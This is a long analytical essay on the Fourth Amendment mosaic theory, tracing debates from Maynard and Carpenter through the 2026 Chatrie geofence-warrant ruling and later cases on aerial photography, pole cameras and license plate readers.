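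His book *The Digital Fourth Amendment* (2025) has a chapter on the mosaic theory, whose questions he now calls "unanswerable". It also contains a more developed alternative. As Tokson's *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of the book, describes it, Kerr would extend *Carpenter* to a type of record only if it meets three conditions:

- The record is of a new kind, with no equivalent before the digital age.
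- It reveals private personal information that the state is unlikely to have a legitimate interest in.
- People cannot realistically avoid creating it.

This test does not depend on how much police collect. In the book, Kerr concludes that logs of the websites a person visits pass the test but ride-sharing records fail, partly because people can travel in other ways. He still thinks *Carpenter* was wrongly decided, but he presents it as an equilibrium-adjustment for network records in *The Carpenter Adjustment* (2026), a chapter of the book that he posted online before the argument in *Chatrie*.

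Tokson praised the chapter on the mosaic theory but thought it missed the theory's point. An all-or-nothing rule must treat forty seconds of government video of the area around a home the same as forty years of it, though the first hardly affects anyone's privacy and the second would. In a shorter review, *Fourth Amendment Law by Analogy*, Tokson (2026) added that Kerr's approach is clear and workable but would leave license plate tracking records and most of the disputed kinds of online data unprotected.

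Kerr's alternative has a line-drawing problem too. He would have courts adjust a rule only when a technology has transformed how the rule works, and Tokson found few guidelines in Kerr's book for deciding when that has happened. Officers would not know exactly what to do until a court had classified the technique.

Kerr seems to allow that the balance could shift. According to a reader's review of his book, he added a caveat that AI could make it easier for the government to build a complete picture of people's private lives.

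### Can zeros add up to something?

Judge Sentelle's objection in 2010 was simpler than any of Kerr's. He argued that zero privacy in each trip adds up to zero privacy overall. This depends on the unstated premise that the privacy of a whole equals the sum of the privacy of its parts. Let P(A) be the privacy a person has in fact A. Sentelle is right if P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B). But suppose that combining the facts adds a further amount, C, so that P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B) + C. Then a person with no privacy in either fact alone still has privacy C in the two together.

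Pieces of information can reveal something together that none of them reveals alone. For example, suppose a secret digit is either 0 or 1. A fair coin flip sets a second digit to 0 or 1, and a third digit is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees only the second digit or only the third learns nothing about the secret, but someone who sees both can work it out with certainty.

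Location data also reveals more in combination. *When Enough Is Enough* (2014), by Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues, gave the example of three people who each go from Union Square to Washington Square in New York. Those two points don't distinguish them, but a third does, because one continues to the East Village, one to the West Village and one to Little Italy. The article also cited a study of coarse cell tower data in which as few as four points could single out 95% of individuals.

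A critic can accept all this and still object that detectives have always drawn new conclusions from lawful observations. Kerr pointed out that this used to count as good police work, and that officers rely on it to build the probable cause they need for a warrant. If a new conclusion were enough to make a search, officers could conduct a search just by reasoning about what they had lawfully observed.

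Bellovin and colleagues answered with *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which police pointed a thermal imager at a house. The Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they use sense-enhancing technology to learn something about the inside of a home that would otherwise have required physical intrusion. Bellovin and colleagues argued that software can do the same with location data, for example by detecting that a married couple sleep in separate rooms. The comparison is imperfect because the imager measured heat from the house itself, while a tracker records a car on the street. It works best when the data reveals something about life at home and is weaker when the data reveals a visit to a union meeting.

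Ginsburg's argument from actual exposure does not have this difficulty because it does not depend on inference. Suppose a stranger has an even chance of seeing Jones's car on any given day, independently of the other days. The chance that this stranger sees it on all 28 days is found by multiplying the daily chances, not by adding them as Sentelle does, and it is 1 in 2²⁸, or about one in 268 million. Jones therefore ran a real risk of being seen on each day but almost no risk of being seen by the same person every day.

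Kerr had two criticisms of relying on such odds. First, the answer depends on whether a court asks what one stranger would see or what all strangers together would see, and Ginsburg's standard left this unclear. Second, people are bad at estimating how common surveillance is, because it is mostly hidden. Many get their ideas from television crime dramas, so a hit show about officers with advanced equipment could in theory shrink everyone's constitutional rights by leading people to expect more surveillance. The second criticism also applies to Alito's test, but it has less force against a test based on how sensitive the information is.

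The argument about zeros therefore fails logically. Sentelle's position had better support in precedent, because he was bound by *Knotts*, which had not made a driver's privacy depend on how likely anyone was to be watching.

### How is an officer to know?

Even a correct rule may be of little use to police if they can apply it only after the surveillance. Kerr (2011), in *Applying the Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment to Disclosure of Stored Records*, wrote that the obvious question after *Maynard* was "just how much is enough to trigger a search?" An officer who turns on a tracker may not know how long the investigation will last or what another agency has already collected.

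Alito answered that police who are unsure whether they need a warrant can get one. That helps if they already have probable cause, but often they are watching someone in order to find it. An officer with only a hunch would have to stop watching. Brazeal's lower tier would help some officers who lack probable cause, but not those who lack even reasonable suspicion.

Courts could also admit the evidence when an officer honestly misjudged an unclear limit. As Kerr read the Supreme Court's recent cases, judges suppress evidence only when police broke the rules deliberately, recklessly or through gross negligence. This is fair to the officer, but it leaves the person under surveillance without a remedy for the violation of their rights.

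Finally, a court can pick a number. Bellovin and colleagues cited *Maryland v. Shatzer* (2010), in which the Supreme Court held that when a suspect asks for a lawyer during questioning in custody, police may try again to question the suspect without one after the suspect has been out of custody for 14 days. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that the Court gave no reason for choosing 14. Still, police know what the rule is, whereas *Carpenter* left them unsure about periods shorter than seven days. The Court returned to the question of where to draw lines in *Chatrie*, which may be the practical end of the mosaic theory, according to Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*.

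### A limit based on machine learning

Steven Bellovin, Tony Jebara and Sebastian Zimmeck, computer scientists at Columbia University, and Renée Hutchins, a law professor at the University of Maryland, hoped to find a number that was not arbitrary. They proposed that a mosaic exists once police have enough data to predict something about a person with a certain accuracy. The predictions would come from machine learning, in which software finds patterns in one set of data and applies them to another.

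The paper relies on published studies of phone and GPS records, not original data. In one, by Yaniv Altshuler and others, software's accuracy at guessing a phone user's ethnicity changed little for about five weeks, then jumped, and jumped again after about 27 weeks. Its accuracy at identifying a user's partner improved sharply after only five days. In another study, Chaoming Song and others used the phone records of 45,000 people to calculate that human movement was potentially 93% predictable.

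To find the limit, an analyst would choose a question about a person, train software on data from similar people, and plot the software's accuracy against the length of tracking. Bellovin and colleagues looked for a sharp upward bend in the curve, where each extra hour of tracking starts to reveal much more than the hour before. On the invented graph they used as a demonstration, the bend was sharpening fastest between 96 and 108 hours, so they placed the mosaic at about 108 hours, or four and a half days.

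They also needed a way to decide when a prediction was certain enough to invade someone's privacy, so they adapted l-diversity, a measure from database research under which a trait stays hidden if at least *l* values of it remain possible. For a prediction with probability *p*, they set *l* to 1/*p*, rounded down. If software gives a 40% chance that a suspected dealer picked up drugs in San Francisco, 1/*p* is 2.5, so *l* is 2 and some doubt remains. Above 50%, *l* is 1, and they would find a privacy violation if the information was also of a kind that the law protects.

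A 50% threshold is a poor measure of how much police have learned. If 60% of a city's adults are married, software can guess "married" every time and pass the threshold without tracking anyone. If one person in a thousand has a certain illness, location data that raises one driver's probability of having it to 40% reveals a great deal but falls below the threshold. Looking for a bend in the curve would catch the first error, because a guess that needs no data produces a flat line, but it would not fix the second.

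The paper tentatively suggests one week as the longest that police should track someone without a warrant in an average case, mainly because people's routines repeat weekly. One study it cites found that a person's location today is a good predictor of their location exactly a week later. The paper adds that a few days might also reveal a lot, since researchers had worked out the purpose of people's trips from three days of GPS data with about 93% accuracy.

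This evidence only loosely supports the proposed one-week limit, because predicting where someone will be next Tuesday is different from learning that person's religion or state of health. The paper describes an experiment to test the kinds of questions police ask, but nobody had run it, and the paper leaves open whether anyone could. In the blog post *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), Bellovin, the paper's lead author, called the limit "not firm" and said it was still an open question whether courts should adopt the mosaic theory at all.

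The figures also describe the software of the early 2010s and are now mainly of historical interest. Bellovin and colleagues expected the period to shrink as algorithms improved. They wanted it rechecked at least every few years, and wanted the rules to allow for future software analyzing old data. The method lets courts measure whether the whole reveals more than its parts. But an officer would have to track a limit that changes with the technology and varies with the question, which brings back much of the notice problem.

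### Limits on time and limits on tools

Christopher Slobogin, another law professor, wrote a model statute. According to Kerr, it separates targeted surveillance in public, targeted requests for data held by institutions, and general searches not aimed at one person. Each has its own standards for different lengths of time, with limits such as 20 minutes or 48 hours. Bellovin and colleagues reported that a search of more than 48 hours would need a warrant except in an emergency. Slobogin based the 48-hour limit on how long police may hold an arrested person before they must consult a judge, and acknowledged that it had nothing to do with how intrusive the surveillance was.

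An arbitrary line is less of a problem in a statute than in a constitutional ruling. Kerr himself wrote that legislatures have the advantage of being able to draw arbitrary lines, hold hearings and correct mistakes. A 48-hour limit gives police clear notice in ordinary cases. But it does not by itself settle how to count a tracker that records for one hour a day, and it treats two days of tracking a parked car the same as two days of tracking one that is driven often. It also offers no protection until a legislature passes it. Kerr observed that even Slobogin had declined to say how the mosaic theory should work as constitutional law.

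David Gray and Danielle Citron, also law professors, proposed that courts regulate the technology rather than the individual case. Their article *A Shattered Looking Glass* (2013) discusses both the "pitfalls and potential" of the mosaic theory, and Fairbanks (2021) cites it in *Masterpiece or Mess* on the extent of modern surveillance. Under their proposal, a form of capability test, a court would ask whether a tool makes broad surveillance possible. If it does, police would have to follow the same rules whenever they used it, whether for an hour or a month. Nobody would have to count days or add up investigations, and officers would know the rule before using the tool.

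This puts two writers who sympathized with the mosaic theory close to its leading critic, Kerr, who also wanted rules that apply to a technique from its first use. Both approaches have the drawback that police may need a warrant for a few minutes of tracking that reveals almost nothing. A rule about tools also has to define the tool, which is fairly easy for a GPS tracker but harder for an ordinary computer that an officer uses to combine public records. The rule would not apply at all to an officer who wrote down the same thirty sightings in a notebook.

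## Did the Supreme Court's 2026 phone location ruling replace the question of how much?

The ruling did replace that question for phone location records, at least when a court decides whether there was a search. On June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain these records from a company, even if the records cover only two hours. *Carpenter* had protected seven days of records and left shorter periods undecided. In *Chatrie*, the justices refused to set any minimum, partly for reasons that critics of the mosaic theory had been giving since 2010.

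### Nineteen phones near a credit union

On May 20, 2019, a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a church next door and seemed to be talking on a phone. Police couldn't find out anything more. On June 14 they asked a Virginia magistrate for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. Police use these warrants when they have a place and a time but no suspect.

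This warrant went to Google, whose Location History service recorded the position of a user's phone about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. It could also estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. More than 500 million people had turned the service on, and it kept recording even if they deleted the app they had used to turn it on. According to the Supreme Court, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

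Google had worked out a three-step procedure with law enforcement, and the officers followed it:

1. Google gave them data, without names, on every phone within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. There were 19 users.
2. The officers chose nine of the 19. Google sent the movements of those nine over two hours, including places outside the circle, still without names.
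3. The officers chose three of the nine, and Google identified them.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area right after it. The trial judge admitted the data because the police had acted in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, held that there had been no search because Chatrie had voluntarily given Google the two hours of data. The full Fourth Circuit then split seven to seven on that question.

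Justice Kagan wrote for a five-justice majority that included Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but gave a different reason. Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented.

### Why two hours was enough

Kagan began by comparing Location History with the carriers' records in *Carpenter*. Those records placed Carpenter an average of 101 times a day, each time within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Location History commonly made 720 entries a day. At that rate, two hours yields about 60 entries, fewer than the carriers collected on Carpenter in one day. But each entry is precise enough to show which building the user was in.

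The government replied that a short record reveals little about anyone's life. A single stop at a doctor's office, for example, does not show why the person went. This argument applies *Maynard*'s reasoning in the government's favor. If only a pattern of movements is private, police should be free to take any stretch of data too short to show one.

Kagan first answered that some single trips are already private, and she repeated Sotomayor's list of them from *Jones*. Location History also lets police start with a place and find out who was there, so they could use two hours of it to list the people at a gun show or a political rally.

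Her second answer was that the Court had never understood Fourth Amendment protections to begin only when an intrusion "goes too far", a phrase from a 1922 case about when regulation amounts to taking someone's property. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only the rug has still searched the house. She also cited the brief recordings in *Katz*.

These examples support Kagan's point less than she suggested. Homes and closed phone booths are protected from the first moment, while the government's whole argument was that two hours of location data has no protection. Her word "never" is also hard to reconcile with Alito's opinion in *Jones*, which she joined and which accepted short tracking on public streets. The two positions are easier to reconcile if what matters is that a phone, unlike a car, goes indoors with its owner.

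The third answer was about the database. An officer who attaches a GPS tracker for two hours has to guess which two hours will matter, while an officer with access to Location History can wait until after the crime and choose them from a complete record. Kagan saw the danger in the government's ability to reach all of a person's movements, in public and private, which gave it "a virtual panopticon". (The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which unseen guards could watch any inmate at any time.) Taking only the useful hours was convenient for the police and did little to limit their power.

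Finally, Kagan argued that a court must be able to tell whether an act is a search when the act begins. At oral argument the government had conceded that tracking someone into a private home, even for two hours, would "probably" be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered with a line from a 1948 case, *United States v. Di Re*, that a search "is good or bad when it starts". An officer requesting records cannot know whether they will place someone inside a house, so whether the request is a search cannot depend on what the records show.

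This is the best of the four arguments, though Alito had a precedent against it. In *Karo*, the second beeper case, the Court excluded location information from the private part of a journey and let prosecutors use the public part. Alito would have done the same here if the data had shown Chatrie in a private place. But officers following a beeper can turn off the receiver when the car reaches a house, whereas officers who request two hours of records get everything in them. Here, the second batch of data showed people going to and from homes, a school and a hospital.

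### When would the clock reset?

In her ninth footnote, Kagan asked how any minimum would work. Suppose police could take up to six hours of data without a warrant. Could an officer request 6 a.m. to noon, and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? If state and federal agencies both investigated a crime, as could have happened with this robbery, would each get six hours? She thought such a rule would keep defendants and judges "guessing for years to come", quoting a 2014 decision on searching the phones of people under arrest.

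Kerr had raised these puzzles about grouping in 2012, and he raised them again before *Chatrie*. In a brief to the justices, Kerr (2026) asked whether police with a one-week limit could take six days and 23 hours of records, then do it again. He added a more basic problem, that the invasiveness of any new fact depends on what the police already know. He urged the Court to reject the distinction between short and long surveillance and the mosaic theory behind it. He also thought the government should win, because Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on.

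The Court accepted the objection but still ruled against the government. If courts can't draw a workable line between a little location data and a lot, they must treat either every amount as a search or none. The difficulty of drawing lines is no reason to prefer one over the other. Kerr had offered courts the same choice for GPS tracking in 2012. Kagan chose full protection because of what the database could reveal.

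Kerr called the opinion "surprising" and "expansive" in *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*. He said people might now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they do at home.

### From the amount taken to the power to take it

In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court held that the government conducts a search when it accesses historical phone location information, and it attached no number to that holding. The police had obtained two hours of data, but it would be a mistake to read the ruling as lowering the limit from seven days to two hours. Stevens & Lee came close to this reading when they wrote that "the ceiling is low". Alito understood the rule to cover any such information from a third party, "however brief the duration". On his reading, even a single location point would need a warrant, although nobody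 in the case had asked for only one.

The ruling is therefore closer to a capability test than to a duration threshold. Kagan did not use the term "capability test," but she considered that the method let the police take precise past locations, indoors and out, for anyone who used the service. She also reasoned that many users consult the records as a private journal of where they have been, and that it is hard to use a phone without creating records like these.

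Police benefit because an officer about to request phone location records from a company now knows that the request is a search, without counting hours or asking what another agency has. The drawback, which Tokson pointed out in Kerr's approach, is that an all-or-nothing rule treats forty seconds the same as forty years.

*Chatrie* reduces that drawback somewhat, because the amount of data still matters when a court reviews a warrant. A valid warrant has to be particular, and Kagan wrote that this typically depends on the area and length of time a search covers. A request for two hours around a robbery should be easier to justify than a request for two months. The amount therefore now affects what a warrant may allow, rather than whether police need one. If police obtain someone's data without a warrant, that person no longer has to show that the police took too much.

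The ruling also supersedes some of the decisions that divided lower courts after *Carpenter*. The result in *People v. Edwards*, the New York case on two days of carrier records, is incompatible with *Chatrie*. The effect on *Sims v. State*, the Texas case, is less clear because *Sims* involved real-time tracking and *Chatrie* concerned stored records.

### Alito's three differences

Alito thought the majority had abandoned the limits that made *Carpenter* tolerable. He compared the two cases on duration, comprehensiveness and voluntariness, and found Chatrie's claim weaker on all three.

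On duration, Alito compared two hours with the 127 days of records that one carrier had produced in *Carpenter*, and said two hours was "surely" too short to make an all-encompassing record. Kagan replied that *Carpenter* had drawn its line at seven days. Alito accepted that, but two hours is also far below seven days. His stronger point was that *Carpenter* had distinguished a "brief stretch" of tracking from a long one, and the majority had now dropped that distinction. On footnote 9, he agreed that a minimum would raise awkward questions, but he blamed *Carpenter* for them because it had drawn the seven-day line.

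On comprehensiveness, Alito emphasized that the circle centered on a credit union, a place open to the public. The police had learned whether Chatrie was near it during the robbery and where he went in the hour before and the hour after. Kagan answered that the circle also included the church, and that the data from the second step had no geographic limit. She added that the circle existed only because a warrant set it. If obtaining the data were not a search, officers would need no warrant and could draw the circle wherever they liked.

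The dispute over voluntariness was about the third-party doctrine. Location History, unlike the carriers' records in *Carpenter*, was optional, and the government said only about a third of Google's account holders used it. Kagan thought that figure was almost certainly misleading, since it seemed to include users in countries such as China, where collecting Location History is illegal. Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often or how precisely the service would record their location.

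Kagan used the line-drawing argument again. The government had said the case would be "much closer" if 80 percent of users had enabled the service. Kagan asked whether people would lose their protection if a popular feature went out of fashion, and what would happen to a feature that nearly everyone in one age group used but hardly anyone else did. Almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending email, requires them to opt in to something.

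That reasoning could reach far beyond location records. Alito asked whether police now need a warrant for a person's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. He pointed out that bank records can also show who visits a psychiatrist or gives money to a church, but *Miller* still leaves them unprotected. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* agreed that the Court had not fully explained why location records differ from bank records. A capability test doesn't explain the difference either, because a year of card payments can reveal about as much as a year of movements. TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, expects the third-party doctrine to survive only as a narrow rule that rarely applies.

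Others think courts could narrow the new ruling instead. In Dorf on Law's *A Few Somewhat Random Reactions to the Court's Latest Term, Part One*, Neil Buchanan worried about Kagan's remark that Google's prompt had left out so much, because a company could write a fuller prompt and argue that its users had really consented. Buchanan thought that argument would misread an opinion that was based on how people use phones, but he expected someone to try it.

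### Gorsuch and the officer on foot

Gorsuch asked why following Chatrie digitally for an hour or two invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy when, under *Knotts*, an officer could have tailed him for just as long without it counting as a search.

Kagan's reasoning contains an answer, but it concerns the method rather than Chatrie himself. An officer has to choose whom to follow in advance, and cannot follow everyone, go with them into a bedroom, or return to a street corner as it was three weeks earlier. Location History lets police do something close to all three. But an officer who had happened to follow Chatrie that afternoon would have learned most of what Google handed over. The answer therefore satisfies only those who already accept that courts should judge a method by what it lets police do, rather than by what police did to the defendant.

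Gorsuch avoided the problem by dropping expectations of privacy. He started from the amendment's text, which protects a person's "effects", a word that in 1791 seems to have covered most personal property. In its terms, Google called the location data the user's information, and Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete it. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. Google held the data and could use it for some purposes, but Gorsuch compared this to leaving car keys with a valet, who doesn't come to own the car. Under this much older, property-based approach, the amount of data is irrelevant, because an officer who reads even one page of someone's diary has searched that person's effects.

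Harper (2026), in *Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie*, supported this approach and regretted that no other justice had joined it. He wrote that the legal name for the arrangement is bailment, in which people leave their property with someone else but still own it. Kerr was less sure that the facts fitted. He accepted that people have rights in files they store online, as they do in a rented locker, but he read Google's word "edit" to mean only that users could delete entries, not store other things there or change what the records said.

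Alito objected that the police never got Chatrie's files. Google had used them to make a spreadsheet of facts about where people had been, and in Alito's view nobody owns the historical facts of their own movements. He argued that if Chatrie had written a private memoir about the robbery, police could have asked the proofreader whether it placed him at the credit union.

The property approach gives less protection to someone whom others have only observed. If thirty people each notice a car and write down the time, the notes belong to them, not to the driver. Gorsuch's theory would protect the driver's own travel diary but would be hard to apply to a file that police compiled from those notes, however revealing the file was.

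### What the warrant still has to survive

The Supreme Court decided only that there had been a search. It returned the case to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid at each of its three steps.

Chatrie's challenge to the first step could affect many other investigations. He argued that Google had to look through the records of all its Location History users to find the 19 inside the circle. This, he said, made the warrant a "general warrant", an open-ended permission to search that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. Another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had already condemned geofence warrants on this ground. According to Just Security, if that view prevails, police could also lose the power to ask which phones connected to a cell tower near a murder, or who searched online for a certain poison. Kerr argued that the Fifth Circuit was wrong because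 a scan should be judged by the information it reveals, not by how much data it passes over.

Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have gone further than the majority and found the second and third steps unconstitutional. The warrant stated that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" but gave no criteria and did not require them to succeed. The officers first asked for more data and account details on all 19 users, and settled for nine only because Google insisted. Jackson's complaint resembles the Court's in *Katz*, where the agents had acted with restraint but had set the limits themselves. Here Google had imposed some of the limits, and no judge had reviewed which people the officers picked.

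Even a ruling against the warrant would probably not help Chatrie. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), prosecutors will almost certainly keep the evidence under the good-faith exception, as they did in Carpenter's case. Alito called the majority opinion "advisory" for this reason. He also considered it out of date, because Google moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and now says it can no longer answer such warrants. But many other apps collect locations. The UNC School of Government gave the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long it may keep the data.

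After the case returned to the Fourth Circuit, a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors urged the court to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. By October 20, 2026, the court had scheduled argument, as Mealey's reported in *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026).

### Is the mosaic theory finished?

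Stevens & Lee wrote that *Chatrie* "may spell the practical end" of the mosaic theory, because courts had struggled to say how much data was too much and the justices had now found a search involving two hours of data. Other lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Just Security called it a "modest and incremental expansion" of *Carpenter*, while the law firm ZwillGen (2026) wrote that it "significantly extends" that case. Dorf on Law's *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (2026) described the ruling as a transformation of Fourth Amendment law and read Alito's dissent as a eulogy for the old approach.

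These descriptions conflict less than they seem to. Moving from a carrier's location records to Google's is a small change. Removing the lower limit is a bigger one, because it gives police a rule for every future request, not just those covering long periods.

The mosaic theory no longer determines how much phone location data police may take without a warrant, because they may not take any. The opinion still relies on the theory's central idea, however. A database of everyone's movements is alarming because of what the entries show together, and Kagan took from *Carpenter* the premise that people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". *Chatrie* extends that idea from the month of data police had actually combined in *Maynard* to everything they could have combined.

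In cases that don't involve phone records, both sides can quote the opinion. A prosecutor can use the passage about intrusions that go "too far" to argue that, if protection never begins partway through, observing a car on a public road for the thirtieth time is no more a search than observing it the first time. Judge Sentelle made the same point about adding zeros. A defense lawyer can point out that Kagan also relied on the five justices in *Jones* who thought long GPS tracking was a search, and that all of that tracking took place on public roads.

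The majority did not have to choose between these readings because it distinguished *Knotts* on two grounds. The beeper was a rudimentary device, and the officers had used it only to follow a car on public roads, a fact Kagan called "crucial" to the earlier decision. Location History differed in both respects. A city's network of plate readers differs only in the first, since it can store every driver's movements for months but records only what a person on the sidewalk could see.

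## Does the amount still matter when everything observed was in public view?

The amount still matters to most courts, though few simply count days or photographs. Judges ruling on cameras in public places have mostly asked how much of a person's movements the record covers. One federal appeals court let police film the outside of a house for about eighteen months, while another found a search when police kept 45 days of aerial photographs of a city. *Chatrie* did not settle the question, because the Supreme Court treated the public road as crucial to *Knotts*. Trial judges have since disagreed about license plate readers.

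### Planes over Baltimore

In 2020 Baltimore police began a six-month trial with a contractor whose planes photographed 90 percent of the city for about 12 hours a day, according to the digital rights group EFF. The images showed each person and car as a blurred dot. The contractor kept them for 45 days, or longer if they were needed for a legal case. Local activists sued to stop the program.

The trial judge refused to combine the footage because the planes did not fly at night, as Wilson noted. The full Fourth Circuit disagreed in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) and held that police conduct a search when they access the images. Most people start and end the day at home and have regular habits in between, so officers could connect one day's dot with the next and use other information to work out whose dot it was. The majority compared the program to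 putting an ankle monitor on everyone in Baltimore, at least while they were outdoors in daylight.

The court accepted that people expect a security camera to film them now and then, or an officer to follow them for a while. The activists objected to a database in which police could look up where anybody had been, not to any single photograph.

The vote was eight to seven, with six separate opinions, according to the Maryland State Bar Association's *Maybe City's Soaring Crime Rates Don't Justify Constant Aerial Surveillance After All*. Judge Paul Niemeyer, dissenting, called the majority opinion "the most stunning example of judicial overreach" he had seen in 31 years on the court. By then the flights had ended and the police had deleted most of the images, but Justia's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) explains that the court still had a dispute to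 decide because the police had kept the images that proved useful.

### A camera outside one house

Three weeks later, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, reached the opposite result in *United States v. Tuggle* (2021). Investigators suspected Travis Tuggle of dealing methamphetamine and put three cameras on utility poles near his home. The cameras recorded the outside of the house for about eighteen months, and officers could zoom in and watch live from their desks. The officers counted more than 100 suspected drug deliveries.

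The court reasoned that anyone in the street could have seen the same things and that Tuggle had put up no fence to block the view. It did not think the Supreme Court had required lower courts to use the mosaic theory. The cameras also showed only what happened at one address, not where Tuggle went elsewhere. Unlike the phone records in *Carpenter*, they couldn't show anything from before officers installed them.

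The judges were uneasy about their own ruling. They called the eighteen months of surveillance concerning because it was many times longer than in *Jones* or *Carpenter*, but left it to the Supreme Court or Congress to draw a line. They also warned that under *Katz*, people lose protection as the spread of cameras leads them to expect less privacy. Networks of public and private cameras could eventually record everyone's movements, and by then nobody might have a reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

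The First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts and other parts of New England, split evenly on the same question in *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022). Federal agents had aimed a pole camera at the front of a house in Springfield, Massachusetts, for about eight months. All six judges allowed prosecutors to use the footage, but for different reasons. Three thought the surveillance was not a search, because *Carpenter* had expressly declined to call the use of security cameras into question. The other three thought it was a search, because no neighbor or passerby could have compiled eight months of searchable video of everyone who came and went. They still allowed the footage because the agents had relied in good faith on an older precedent.

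Massachusetts's highest court had already taken the second view under its state constitution. In *Commonwealth v. Mora* (2020), it held that filming two suspects' homes with pole cameras for months was a search, but declined to say where the boundary lay.

A pole camera shows nearly everything that happens outside one building but nothing its residents do elsewhere. The Baltimore planes showed much less detail but covered almost the whole city. Plate readers cover many places, but they record a car only at the moment it passes.

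### The first plate reader cases

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Automated License Plate Readers, the Mosaic Theory, and the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr wrote that he believed *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), another Massachusetts ruling, was the first appellate decision on plate readers. Police who suspected a man of dealing drugs had looked up more than two months of his car's crossings of the two road bridges to Cape Cod, recorded by four cameras. The court found no search, but it applied the mosaic theory and said that there would be a search with enough cameras in enough places. It could not say how many would be enough and, according to Wilson, admitted that it could not define "precisely how detailed a picture" of someone's movements would need a warrant.

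Later courts considered larger numbers and mostly gave the same answer. In *United States v. Sturdivant* (2025), a robbery case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, Judge J. Philip Calabrese called the question "close and difficult" before admitting the evidence. His list of what police had obtained in earlier cases, reproduced in the blog post *N.D.Ohio*, includes two images, "five or six" results, about two dozen snapshots over ten weeks, and 106 results from 33 locations over four and a half months. In one Virginia case, a single query returned the system's maximum of 2,500 results, though these may not all show the same vehicle because users can also search for a type of car.

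Calabrese thought the evidence in his own case was "a qualitative leap forward" from most of these, and that police risked losing such evidence if they kept collecting it without a warrant. But the data missed long stretches of the suspect's driving.

### Norfolk: "not today"

Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia issued the most detailed ruling, *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), on January 27. Two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, had challenged the city's use of plate readers from Flock Safety, the leading supplier. Norfolk had 176 of these cameras, often several at one intersection, so they formed only 75 clusters in a city of 66 square miles with about 1,700 miles of road. The police could also use 43 privately owned cameras.

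The cameras photograph nearly every vehicle that passes in one direction, day and night. Software reads the plate and records the make, color and features such as roof racks and bumper stickers. An officer can search for a plate or a description, or list every car that passed a particular camera. The system normally keeps images for 21 days, down from 30 before a state law took effect in July 2025. Officers can download an image and keep it longer.

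In four and a half months in early 2025, the cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. Both cars were among the 5 percent that the system recorded most often. On an average day, it read each car's full plate two or three times. On days with more than one such reading, the readings were on average 3.5 miles apart for Schmidt and 2.5 miles apart for Arrington, with gaps of about 45 to 50 minutes. Police had never looked up either plate outside the lawsuit.

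Davis therefore let the two drivers challenge the collection and storage of the photographs, but not officers' searches of the database. The city argued that this ended the case, because photographs that nobody looks up don't reveal anyone's movements. Davis thought that might be right but did not rely on it. He then considered what the database could reveal if an officer did search it.

That is a capability test, and Norfolk's system passed it. Davis found that the cameras could not follow a car through the city. They could only show that it had been in one of 75 small areas, and they usually did not show where a trip began or ended or where the driver stopped. To compare this with Baltimore, he imagined covering every aerial photograph with black paper and punching 75 holes in it. He also calculated that the location points in *Carpenter* were 30 to 50 times more frequent than those from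 Norfolk's cameras.

The amount of data therefore matters even under a capability test, since a system with more cameras can reveal more. Davis measured how much the system could collect, not how much police had taken about one person. He admitted that there is no fixed number of data points at which the total becomes too much. He wrote that the result might be different if a city had a camera on one street corner, "and the next, and the next". He had no definite answer for when plate readers would become too intrusive, except that it was "not today" in Norfolk.

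The drivers' best argument was that police could fill the gaps in the plate data. Their experts had used the data and computer models of regional traffic to help reconstruct routes that a driver might have taken. Officers could also combine plate readers with doorbell cameras, interviews or ordinary tailing. Davis rejected this "jigsaw theory". He reasoned that the more work police must do to work out a driver's movements, the less the cameras themselves can be said to have recorded them. In Baltimore, by contrast, the images already showed the whole journey, and officers mainly had to find out whose it was.

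This is consistent with the weak form of the mosaic theory that Tokson defended, which adds up information of only one kind. It also means that police could assemble a nearly complete record from several incomplete sources without the use of any one source counting as a search. The drivers' approach has the opposite problem of covering too much, because almost any police tool can supply part of a larger record.

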